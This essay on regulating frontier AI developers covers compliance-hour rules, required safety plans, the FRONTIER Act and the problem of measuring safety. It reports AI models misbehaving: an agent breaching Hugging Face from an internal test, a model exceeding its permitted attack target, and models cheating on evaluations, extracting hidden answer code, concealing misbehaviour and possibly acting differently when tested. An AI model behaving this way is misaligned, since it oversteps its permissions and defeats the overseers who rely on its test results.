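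The Accounting Association's study also found smaller accruals, but did not claim that the standard had caused them. It also measured how often the audit changed a company's draft profit by more than 5%. Longer audits were more likely to do so, but this relationship weakened after the reform. The same law made several other changes, any of which could have reduced accruals. According to Asia Economy's *[Dimmed Accounting Reform] ①*, companies that had chosen their own auditor for six years had to accept one appointed by the authorities for the next three, and listed companies had to have their internal controls audited. The Association's study's closest measure of actual harm was embezzlement, and it found no significant link between embezzlement and the new audits of internal controls.

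Corrections to published accounts are another possible measure, and they increased after the reform. Yoon and Chung (2025), in *Regulatory reinforcement, audit effort, and market perceptions of restatements*, examined 12,970 annual observations of listed companies from 2016 to 2022 and attributed about 44% of the increase to longer audits. More corrections could mean worse bookkeeping or better detection, and they favour the second explanation. Investors seem to have agreed, because corrections no longer reduced the weight they gave to a company's reported earnings. A regulator of frontier AI would have the same difficulty interpreting an increase in reported security flaws after a testing requirement. The increase could be good news, but only if the developer then fixed the flaws.

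A minimum can also become a target. From 2011 to 2014 the institute published average audit hours for each industry and size of company, with no sanction attached. Kim and Jeong describe earlier research by Shin and Jeong, who found that auditors' hours moved towards these averages from year to year, and that auditors above the average kept cutting theirs. Extra hours were associated with smaller accruals below the average but made no significant difference above it, so the cuts may have done little damage to Korean accounts. In frontier AI, nobody knows at what point extra testing stops being useful, so a careful developer that cut its testing to the legal minimum could do more harm than a careless developer's extra hours prevented.

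Jeong Do-jin, a professor of business administration at Chung-Ang University, objects that a guaranteed minimum removes the incentive to compete on quality, and wants the system to have an expiry date. Auditors sell their time, so a minimum guarantees them income. An AI developer that has to pay for its own testing will instead look for the cheapest hours that qualify.

### Where the hours go

The same number of inspection hours can produce very different results depending on where inspectors spend them. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the environmental regulator to test more frequent inspections of industrial plants (*The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, 2018). They doubled the inspection rate for a treatment group, in effect raising it to the legal minimum, and left the rate for a comparison group unchanged. The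 regulator had to assign the extra visits at random. Inspectors did visit the treated plants more often, but those plants complied only slightly more with pollution limits than the comparison group.

Duflo and colleagues trace the weak result to the choice of plants. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it concentrated on the suspected worst offenders. Half the plants received less than one inspection a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. The extra random visits found fewer extreme violators. In a simulation based on a model fitted to the experiment, they estimated that inspections the regulator chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. The estimate is consistent with what the inspectors found.

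This is a serious problem for a rule that spreads hours evenly. A regulator of frontier AI has only a handful of companies to inspect, so choosing among them matters less than choosing what to test within each one. Suppose a developer has ten systems that could expose its model weights, and one of them has a badly configured connection to an outside supplier. If the law divides 2,000 hours equally, that system gets 200. An experienced tester who suspected the connection might spend 1,000 hours on it and still have time to look briefly at the others. A rule that fixed only the total would allow this, but it would also allow the developer to send its testers to the nine systems where they were least likely to find anything.

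How well a regulator uses discretion depends on what it knows. Duflo and colleagues found that the Gujarat regulator knew rather little about which plants polluted most, and that better monitoring would have reduced emissions. An AI regulator in its first years would probably know even less about which of a developer's systems were weak. It could use a fixed minimum of hours to learn where to look, assigning some at random and the rest based on early results.

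### Training that people click through

Companies often require security training because regulators or insurers expect it. It is a typical checklist item, since a manager can print a list of everyone who has completed it. It is also relevant to the theft of model weights, because attackers often get into a network by sending an employee a deceptive (phishing) email.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) followed 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large American hospital system, through eight months of simulated phishing in 2023. Every employee had to take an online security course each year. Because they had joined at different times, some had finished the course the week before a test email arrived and others many months earlier. If the course worked and its effect faded, as earlier research suggested it would, recent trainees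 should have clicked on phishing links less often than the others.

Employees whose training was more than a year out of date did no worse than those who had just finished the course. For every 30 days since the course, the odds of clicking changed by a factor of 0.998. That difference is too small to separate from chance, and it is a slight decrease, whereas a fading benefit would have increased the odds. Ho and colleagues didn't assign the training dates at random, and people who put off training may differ from people who do it promptly. The comparison would also miss a benefit that never faded. Still, completion dates would not have helped an inspector predict who was likely to click.

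The study also included a randomized experiment on a second kind of training, shown immediately after an employee clicks on a simulated phishing email. Ho and colleagues randomly assigned people to five groups of roughly 3,950 each. Four groups saw different versions of the training when they clicked, and the control group saw only an error page. On average, the trained groups' click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. The content of the email mattered far more. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a fake Outlook password message, while almost 31% clicked on one about holiday policy.

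An attacker may need only one employee to click. Suppose 10% of untrained employees and 8.3% of trained ones would click on a phishing email, and the attacker sends it to 20 people who decide independently. Training lowers the chance of at least one click from about 88% to about 82%, so it changes behaviour, but the attacker will still usually get a click. With 100 recipients, the chance is above 99.9% either way.

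The time records help explain the small effect. More than half the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed fewer than a quarter of them. Those who completed an interactive version were 19% less likely to click on a later email, but they may have been more careful to begin with. A rule forcing everyone to keep the page open for ten minutes would increase the recorded time, but not necessarily employees' attention.

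Ho and colleagues cite a more encouraging study of 7,089 Korean organisations, in which Kweon and others found that more time spent on security training went with fewer security incidents. The study has the advantage of counting incidents rather than clicks, but an organisation that spends heavily on training may also spend heavily on software updates and skilled staff, so the training may explain little of the difference. The largest earlier experiment like the hospital's covered 14,000 employees of one organisation over 15 months. Lain and others found that employees who received training clicked slightly more often than those who received none.

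Phishing training is a weak form of safety work, and hospital staff lack the expertise of security engineers. A skilled team that spent an hour attacking the systems that hold model weights would probably find more than a nurse would learn from an hour of training videos.

### When AI agents do the hours

Hours of human work are a rough sign of effort because each hour costs a wage and occupies someone's attention, and the worker's qualifications give some idea of the skill involved. At an assumed $150 an hour, 2,000 hours of security testing costs $300,000 and has people examining the systems that matter. AI agents, which are programs that carry out computer tasks with little supervision, undermine all of these reasons for counting hours. A developer could meet a 2,000-hour annual requirement in one hour by running 2,000 copies of an agent. At $5 per copy, this would cost $10,000, and no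 employee would have to read the results.

Hours would not measure skill well either. A new agent might find in ten minutes a flaw that last year's version missed in a week. A developer that bought the better agent could finish the same search in far fewer hours and fall short of the requirement, while a rival with a slower agent complied easily. Excluding agents from the count would also be a mistake if they are better testers than people, as reports about Mythos suggest they may be.

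*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, treats the falling cost of compliance as an opportunity. It lists work that future agents could do cheaply, including safety evaluations, attacks on other models, monitoring for incidents, transparency reports and letters to regulators. It proposes "automatability triggers", which would delay a law from taking effect until software could do most of the compliance work. In one example, a rule on exporting dangerous models would take effect a month after the Secretary of Commerce found a tool that could identify the covered models for no more than $10,000 each, with error rates of at most 1%. The paper concedes that the danger might arrive before such a tool exists.

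Cheaper compliance is good when a law requires a specific task, such as testing for a dangerous capability, provided that the task is done equally well. But it weakens a law that requires 2,000 hours of work, because the legislature used the hours as a proxy for serious effort. Raising the minimum to 20,000 hours would help only until AI agents became ten times cheaper.

Automation does little to reduce the burden of some duties. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* gives the example of a rule that makes developers wait six months before distributing the weights of their most advanced models, a delay that AI agents can't shorten. Such a rule gives others time to prepare, though they may not use it. The paper also notes that some tests need people to write prompts and judge the answers, so automation would not lower their cost the way it would for other duties.

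Supporters of hours rules can build on that last exception and count only human review by qualified people. The law could require named reviewers with relevant experience, bar them from working on the product they review, and make them record which results they examined and what they decided. Agents could do as much additional testing as the developer liked. Each hour would again cost a professional wage, and the inspector could check the reviewers' credentials about as easily as their timesheets.

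This reply is a good one, but it does more to ensure that reviewers are present than that they pay attention. If agents produce 200,000 possible findings in a year and the law requires 2,000 hours of human review, reviewers have 36 seconds for each finding. They would have to rely on an agent to sort the findings first, and a tired reviewer might approve whatever it recommended. The regulator could plant known flaws among the findings and see how many the reviewers caught. But it would then be measuring results, and it would need experts to design the flaws and keep them realistic. In Glaeser and Shleifer's terms, K would rise again, which would remove much of the original reason for counting hours.

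A time requirement works better when the time is for outside evaluators. An evaluator that was due twenty days with a model but got nine knows immediately and can report the breach at almost no cost to the regulator, though it may not do so if it fears losing the developer's next contract. As agents take over more of the testing, computing power may become a better unit than time. Ee and colleagues note that developers often limit how quickly outsiders can query a model and could lift those limits for outside testers. A law could go further and require a developer to give evaluators computing power equal to a fixed fraction of what its own testers use. The evaluators' allowance would then grow as the developer automated its own tests.

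## The case for requiring a safety plan and judging its adequacy

Required compliance hours are easy to check but may do little to improve safety, and rewards for good results depend on measuring safety. Management-based regulation instead requires each developer to write its own safety plan, which someone outside the company can judge.

Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, argue for applying this approach to AI. They compare fixed rules to guardrails on a road, which only help if the builders know where the road goes. Regulators don't know where AI is heading, because developers keep changing their models and customers keep finding new uses for them. A fixed rule can also fail to prevent the harm it targets. If a law stops developers from using race as a variable, a model may still learn to discriminate by using zip codes that correlate with race. Coglianese and Crum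 prefer a leash, meaning regulation that gives a firm room to explore but requires its staff to monitor the system during training, testing and use.

They criticize fixed performance targets as well as prescribed work. A uniform test suits a narrow product, so a regulator can give a car's AI-assisted brakes the same test as any other brakes. A general-purpose model is harder to test because people use it for research, coding, drafting and much else. A regulator could test for a few known dangers but would miss uses nobody had thought of.

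Part of this argument is about AI as a whole, from skin cancer detectors to film recommendations. Frontier developers are more alike, so the case for them rests mainly on how quickly the technology changes and how varied its uses are.

One of Coglianese and Crum's examples also shows how a leash can fail. In 2018, a self-driving car struck and killed a woman crossing a dark road in Arizona. The car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but couldn't work out what she was. The human driver was supposed to take over if the system failed, but the driver was allegedly watching television on her phone. Yet a written plan to put a human driver in every car would have looked sensible.

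### From broad principles to specific rules

In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) treat the choice between flexible and fixed requirements as a matter of degree. A law could require AI systems to be safe and secure, or it could specify the exact protocol for testing a model's dangerous capabilities. Specific rules give developers more certainty and cost less to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better and suit a regulator that doesn't yet know which practices work.

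Schuett and colleagues therefore recommend starting with principles, while regulators urgently build their own expertise and closely oversee how developers apply those principles. The requirements should probably become more specific over time.

Weight security shows how this could happen. The first law might only require developers to protect their model weights against the attackers most likely to want them. Each developer would choose its own defences, and the regulator would see them all. Suppose after three years most of the close calls had come from companies where a single employee could copy the weights. The regulator could then require every developer to have a second person approve any copying, based on evidence it didn't have at the start.

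The recommendation assumes that the risks are poorly understood, that safety practices are immature, and that developers are best placed to improve them. It also depends heavily on oversight, because if a legislature passes the principles but never pays for experts to apply them, each developer will decide for itself what "safe" means.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, turns this approach into detailed legal duties. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with four other members from both parties, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

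The bill applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It sorts their developers by how much they and their affiliates earned and spent over the previous 36 months. A large developer had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A very large one had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. Large developers must publish a frontier AI framework, follow it and pay for a yearly audit. Very large developers also need a review of whether the framework is adequate.

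Because a developer must meet both the revenue and the spending thresholds, a company that had spent $20 billion on AI but sold almost nothing would not count as large. It could train a very powerful model for its own use without publishing a framework or hiring an auditor. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would run the system, could raise the thresholds but not lower them. If better training methods produced equally dangerous models with a tenth of the computing power, those models could fall outside the Act until Congress amended it.

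A framework must cover nine topics, including the level of capability the developer treats as dangerous, how it decides whether to release a model or use it internally, how it secures its models' weights, and how it responds to incidents. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements within 180 days of enactment and review them every year, so they could become more specific, as Schuett and colleagues recommend.

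Two outsiders then check the developer's work. Once a year, an auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with its own framework. An independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body licensed by the Under Secretary, assesses whether the framework and the company's governance, monitoring and safeguards are adequate. The IVO decides how often to report, based on how severe the risks are and how fast they change, but it must report at least once every six months. If new information overturns an earlier favourable finding, the IVO must report that within seven days. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time, for example after a serious incident.

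The table sorts the main provisions of the FRONTIER Act by type.

| Provision | What decides compliance | Type of rule |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports within 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Whether the report arrives on time | Input |
| An audit every year and an assessment at least every six months | Whether they take place | Input |
| Framework on nine topics | Whether it covers them and the developer follows it | Management-based |
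| Adequacy assessment | Whether safeguards are good enough for the risk | Management-based, judged against an outcome |
| IVO's licence | Whether the models it verified reached an acceptable level | Outcome, applied to the IVO |
| Emergency order | Whether a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Outcome |

The licence rule is unusual because it holds the IVO responsible for the developer's results. The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if models it verified fall short of the acceptable level. The IVO can keep its licence by showing that it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer did not carry it out.

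This gives an IVO a good reason to look hard for problems and to record every weakness it can think of, because having recorded a weakness may save its licence later. A report with 300 recommendations would protect the IVO better than one with three, but would be less useful to a developer deciding what to fix first.

### How much risk is acceptable

Under the FRONTIER Act, safeguards are acceptable if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. In its simplest form, a model passes if

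B > p × L,

where B is the expected benefit, p is the chance of a catastrophe and L is the loss it would cause.

Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $100 billion, and a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. The model passes if the chance of catastrophe is below 1%. An IVO that estimated the chance at 0.5% would approve the safeguards, and one that estimated it at 2% would not. It is hard to see what evidence could settle their disagreement.

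The formula also allows more risk from more useful models. If the benefits doubled to $200 billion, the developer could accept a 2% chance of the same catastrophe. That trade may be reasonable for a medical treatment, where the patients who bear the risk also get the benefit. But most of the people put at risk by frontier AI would have no say in the decision, and the definition does not specify whose benefits count.

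A second problem is that the test compares totals. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 0.9%, so the expected loss is $90 billion and the model passes. A $10 million safeguard would cut the chance to 0.1% and the expected loss to $10 billion, but on a literal reading of the definition the developer would not have to buy it. British workplace safety law avoids this problem by requiring employers to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable. The Under Secretary could perhaps do something similar, because the bill lets that official set minimum requirements for assessments.

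### Whether required plans change what firms do

Fourteen American states passed laws that required factories to study their production processes and plan how to release fewer toxic chemicals. In *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?*, Lori Snyder Bennear (2007) used records from just over 31,000 factories to compare those covered by such laws with those that were not.

Bennear found that factories under planning laws cut their toxic releases more than other factories did, with a difference of nearly 30%. They were also more likely to change their production to create less waste. The effect lasted about six years after a state adopted its law. The result is encouraging, particularly because some of these laws, including Massachusetts's, did not require firms to carry out their plans.

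The comparison is limited because states chose whether to pass these laws, and those that did may have differed in other ways. The factories also reported their own releases. Still, a study of this size is better evidence than anything available on planning duties for AI.

The result may not apply well to frontier developers. A factory that wastes less of a chemical buys less of it, so making a plan can reveal ways to save money. If factories made the cheapest changes first, that would also explain why the effect faded. A developer that studied its catastrophic risks would probably find fewer measures that paid for themselves, since outsiders would get most of the benefit.

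Developers' existing plans also look weak. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria based on risk management in other safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and addresses risks, and who is responsible.

The companies scored between 8% and 35%. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company could reach 52% just by adopting the best practices already in the frameworks. Nearly all the companies failed to quantify the risk they would accept, specify the capabilities that would make them pause development, or describe a systematic search for unknown risks.

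These scores measure documents, and a company may do more or less than its documents promise. The criteria also reflect a particular view of good risk management. A developer could fairly object that a precise risk limit means little when nobody can estimate the risk precisely. But under the FRONTIER Act, someone would have to estimate the risk at least roughly to decide whether a model's benefits outweighed it.

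The scores also show a weakness of audits that check only compliance. A company could pass such an audit by following a poor framework, such as one that scores 20%. The 65 criteria could help an IVO spot what is missing, but companies could also treat them as a checklist and add a paragraph for each criterion to raise their scores.

### Plans followed only on paper

The main objection to required plans is that a company can write one to satisfy the inspector and carry on as before. Compliance audits can also encourage weak plans. Suppose one developer promises an attack exercise every month and carries out 11 in a year, while another promises "regular testing" and carries out two. An auditor would find that only the first had departed from its plan. California's law creates a similar incentive, because it penalises developers that depart from their own frameworks.

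An adequacy review answers this part of the objection well, because the reviewer can tell the second company that two exercises are not enough. The FRONTIER Act would also give IVOs access to unredacted records, staff and systems, so they would not have to rely on the written plan. In the Arizona case, a reviewer would have learned from the plan that each car had a human driver. By sitting in on a few night shifts, or checking recordings of them, the reviewer might also have learned that some drivers weren't watching the road.

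Employees could also reveal that a company ignores its plan, since they see what happens between visits. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticises the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. The bill does let members of the public report serious safety incidents confidentially, but a company may ignore its plan for years before doing so causes an incident.

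Finding a weakness doesn't guarantee that anyone fixes it. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer has 14 days after an assessment to tell the IVO how it will respond to the recommendations. The IVO then has seven days to give an opinion on whether the response is adequate. Within 30 days of the assessment, the developer must send that opinion to the Under Secretary and publish a redacted version of the IVO's report.

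The bill's penalties for very large developers can reach $1 million a day. They cover failures such as not hiring an IVO, denying it access, not filing reports and misrepresenting facts, but the list omits having an inadequate plan or leaving a known weakness in place. A developer could apparently avoid any penalty under that section by reporting, honestly and on time, that it intended to do nothing about a known weakness. The Under Secretary must write regulations on when corrective action is mandatory, but the penalty list also omits breaches of those regulations.

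The government's other main enforcement power is much more severe. The Secretary of Commerce can suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. An IVO that finds such a risk must refer the matter within 72 hours. But many serious weaknesses are not imminent dangers, so a developer whose weights a skilled team could steal within a month might face only public criticism. Congress could fill this gap by penalising developers that miss a deadline for a required fix, with a right of appeal in case the IVO is wrong.

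The system also needs people qualified to judge the plans. A very large developer's duty to hire an IVO begins no earlier than a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first IVO able to take on a client. If no organisation qualifies, the duty never begins. In June, before the bill appeared, the Institute for Security and Technology warned in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) that federal proposals relied on evaluation methods, measures of loss of control and certified assessors that did not yet exist. It feared that Congress would quickly displace state laws and leave no working replacement for years.

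The Under Secretary's office may be the weakest part of the bill. Obernolte and Trahan's earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, authorised $100 million a year for three years and special pay for technical experts. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill has dropped these provisions and does little more than define the new post. Yet before licensing an IVO, the Under Secretary must find every element of its proposed methods adequate. Without specialists, the office could only check that the application was complete, so the regulator's review would become a paper exercise instead of the developer's compliance.

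### Illinois and the competing federal bills

Illinois already has a law, SB 315, that requires yearly audits starting in 2028. The FRONTIER Act's first yearly audits would be due a year after enactment, so if Congress passed it in spring 2027, they would start at about the same time. The federal bill would also require assessments of very large developers at least twice a year.

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act could put Illinois's audit at risk. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would keep any state law more protective than the federal one.

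This would leave some uncertainty. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide whether a state law was more protective. Which law was more protective wouldn't be obvious if, for example, a state audited more companies than the federal government did but audited each less often.

Two other federal bills would give officials more direct control. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems and let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, compared with the FRONTIER Act's $1 million for ordinary violations.

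The kill switch bill has a large gap, however, because it covers only systems offered to third parties and only incidents outside structured testing. Two days before the bill was introduced, OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The bill might not have covered that breach, which began inside an internal test and involved an unreleased model. The FRONTIER Act explicitly covers risks from internal use.

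The American AI Security Act would have the National Security Agency examine each covered model before release and again after major changes. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the agency would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30. A developer could generally release the model only after carrying out the agency's recommendations, whereas the reviewer's opinion under the FRONTIER Act isn't binding. But if the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, so an understaffed agency would approve models by default.

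Josh Gottheimer, one of the bill's sponsors, argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviewers. He is probably right about weapons, where the most relevant evidence may be classified. But a review before release would reveal little about how a company manages risk during the earlier months of training and internal use. Congress could have the agency test for weapons-related capabilities and an IVO follow the company's work all year.

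None of these federal bills is law. In August, Suhas Subramanyam, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wanted a committee to take up the bill in September and add rules on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). By 17 September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Trahan had not released the full text of her revision by the end of November.

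Any bill that Congress has not passed when the current session ends in early January will lapse. Ted Lieu, who introduced the kill switch bill with the Republican Nathaniel Moran, wants to pass it before then. He is also drafting a bill on testing, audits and disclosure that would leave states free to go further. Sponsors of the other bills will probably have to reintroduce them.

They will face a different Congress. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, and that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring sees support in both parties for compulsory risk frameworks, but cautions that divided government makes the scope and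 timing of any law uncertain, since a Republican president can veto what the new majorities pass.

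## Whether safety can be measured well enough to reward

An outcome-linked benefit works only if the measured result improves when the risk of serious harm falls. The benefit could depend on a model's dangerous-capability scores, the strength of its safeguards, the outcome of security exercises or the number of incidents.

### What each result shows about harm

A dangerous-capability score measures how well a model performs tasks that could help someone do serious harm, such as working out why a virology experiment failed or turning a software flaw into a working attack. A low score is good evidence of low risk, provided the testers worked hard to elicit the model's best performance, because a model that can't do a task won't help an attacker do it, however the attacker asks. But developers can rely on this argument less and less. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*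 reports that in 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all added precautions because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons. A high score doesn't show that harm is likely, since an attacker still needs materials, practical skill and a motive.

Safeguards include training a model to refuse dangerous requests and adding filters that block dangerous answers. Testers measure their strength by trying to get past them. The result applies to misuse by customers but not to theft, because someone who copies the weights can run the model without the filters. There is little evidence about how much safeguards hinder people in practice. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of hacking tasks run for the UK's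 AI Security Institute. Half the participants who had AI met refusals, and 40% of those had to follow up three or more times. The refusals usefully slowed people down but did not stop them.

A security exercise tests whether a developer can prevent the theft of its model weights, under conditions fairly close to a real attack. It does not test other routes to harm, so a developer with a perfect result might still sell a model that helps its customers build weapons.

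Incident counts record things that actually went wrong, but they depend on how hard the developer looks for them. Suppose one developer has 20 incidents in a year and detects 18 of them, while another has 50 and detects 10. The second reports fewer incidents and would get the reward.

METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, gives another reason to distrust low incident counts. In June it reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes cheated and concealed misbehaviour. METR was partly reassured that these problems were visible, because this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would catch worse ones. If future models showed far fewer problems, METR could become more worried, since the models might have learned to avoid detection. Rewarding low counts could therefore mean rewarding a developer for a result that made METR more worried.

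### Weak models and safe models

Low capability and good safety can both prevent harm, but they are different results. An attacker may get no help from a model because it is too weak to provide any or because good safeguards stop it.

How testers count refusals depends on whether they want to measure what a model can do or what a customer would get from it. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can carry out biology tasks with potential for misuse, leaves refused tasks out of its scores. Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 dangerous tasks and completes nine of the other ten. Leaving out the refusals gives a score of 90%, a rough estimate of what the model can do. Counting them as failures gives 9%, which is closer to what a customer would get. A regulator that wants to know what a thief could do with stolen weights needs the 90% score.

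A benefit tied to low capability would reward developers for building weaker models. Few frontier developers would try to earn it, because they sell capability, so it would mostly go to companies that had fallen behind. There is still a good case for regulating weak models more lightly, as some EU rules do, because they need less oversight even if their developers took no extra care.

Safety can also improve while capability rises. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond the target it has permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards it has in normal use, did so 48% of the time, compared with 0% for GPT-6 Astra, a more capable model. This measure is much closer to what a benefit should reward, because it concerns what the model does rather than what it can do. But OpenAI was testing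 its own models, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual.

### How many clean years it would take

A year without a catastrophe is weak evidence of safety, and a short calculation shows how many such years a regulator would need. Suppose a model has the same chance p of causing a catastrophe in every year of use, and the years are independent. The chance of n years without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest risk that is still consistent with a clean record at 95% confidence, we look for the p that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

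(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

By the statistical rule of three, a hundred clean years show only that the yearly risk is probably below 3%. To show that it is below 1 in 10,000, a regulator would need about 30,000 clean model-years (one model in use for one year). If it could watch 20 frontier models at a time, that would take 1,500 years.

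A limit of 1 in 10,000 is not unusually strict. For a catastrophe that would cost $10 trillion, it still allows an expected loss of $1 billion a year from each model.

A shorter record does little to help a regulator tell a high risk from a low one. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 forecasters and biology experts how likely it was that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%, which covers every human cause, not only AI. If that were the true yearly risk, the chance of a decade without such an outbreak would be about 97%, compared with 99.9% if the yearly risk were 0.01%.

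Developers can't speed this up by running 30,000 copies of a model for a year, because the copies share the same weights and the same flaws. A model's clean record also isn't reliable evidence that the next model is safe, because the next model may have new capabilities.

One way round the problem is to break a catastrophe into steps and estimate the probability of each. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance each year that a serious group tries to misuse a model, a 1 in 100 chance that it gets past the safeguards, and a 1 in 10 chance that it then causes a catastrophe. Multiplying the three gives an annual risk of 1 in 10,000, and testers could support the middle figure with only 300 attempts to get past the safeguards, if all of them failed. But a group skilled enough to beat the safeguards is probably also better than most at causing a catastrophe. If its chance of success at the last step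 were 1 in 2, the total risk would be five times higher. The first figure is also guesswork, because people who plan to misuse a model hide their plans.

The rule of three also applies to tests, so Astra's 0% is stronger evidence the more runs OpenAI did. No failures in 100 runs would be consistent with a true rate of 3%, and no failures in 10,000 runs with a rate of 0.03%. If customers gave the model a million such tasks a day, even 0.03% would mean 300 failures a day.

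Security exercises are expensive, so a regulator will have very few of them. If one attack team tries to copy a developer's weights and fails, the exact equation gives an upper limit of p = 0.95, so the regulator can rule out only that such a team would succeed more than 95% of the time. If ten teams fail, the limit falls to 26%.

### How scoring choices change the result

A regulator can run a test thousands of times and still get a number that depends on the scorer's decisions. For example, METR tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do software tasks that the model completes half the time. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

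METR got a different estimate for each way of treating the cheating.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

All three ways of handling the cheating attempts are defensible. METR normally marks them as failures because the model hasn't done the task as set. But breaking into hidden files is a skill that should worry a regulator, which is a reason to count them as successes. Excluding them avoids the choice, but it left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR did not consider any of the resulting numbers a robust measurement, and relied on other benchmarks and the general trend to conclude that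 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. If a law gave lighter audits to models with a time horizon below 40 hours, Sol would qualify under METR's usual method but not under the other two.

The software around a model can matter as much as the scoring rule. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games in which an AI agent must work out the rules and goals. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7% with the organisation's standard set-up and 99.9% with another. In the standard set-up, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The other uses features OpenAI designed for its models, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compress long conversations. With these features and no extra reasoning, Astra scored 96.7%, far above its best result in the standard set-up.

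OpenAI had already found the same effect in an older model. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the company turned on two settings it uses in its own products.

ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result because they have different uses. Results from the standard set-up allow a fair comparison between companies, while the others show what a model can do with its developer's tools. A regulator testing for danger needs the second kind, since an attacker will use whatever works best. A developer seeking a reward for low dangerous capability would prefer the plainest set-up it could defend, and could honestly call it standard.

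ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure safety, but tests of dangerous skills also give conflicting results. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, notes that Astra scored 100% on one hacking test, ExploitBench, and 42.4% on another, ExploitGym. If a law set a 50% limit on "hacking ability", whether Astra exceeded it would depend on which test the drafters had picked.

### Errors in the tests

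Some tests also contain mistakes. OpenAI audited two widely used coding benchmarks in 2026 and stopped recommending both. Coding skill matters for safety because it helps a model attack software or speed up AI research, and OpenAI uses coding benchmark scores in its safety decisions.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) is about a set of 500 programming tasks that people had already reviewed for quality. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that one of its models did not consistently solve and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them, Useful Machines reports. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the set. Models may also have seen the solutions in training, because the tasks came from public code. OpenAI advised researchers to switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro.

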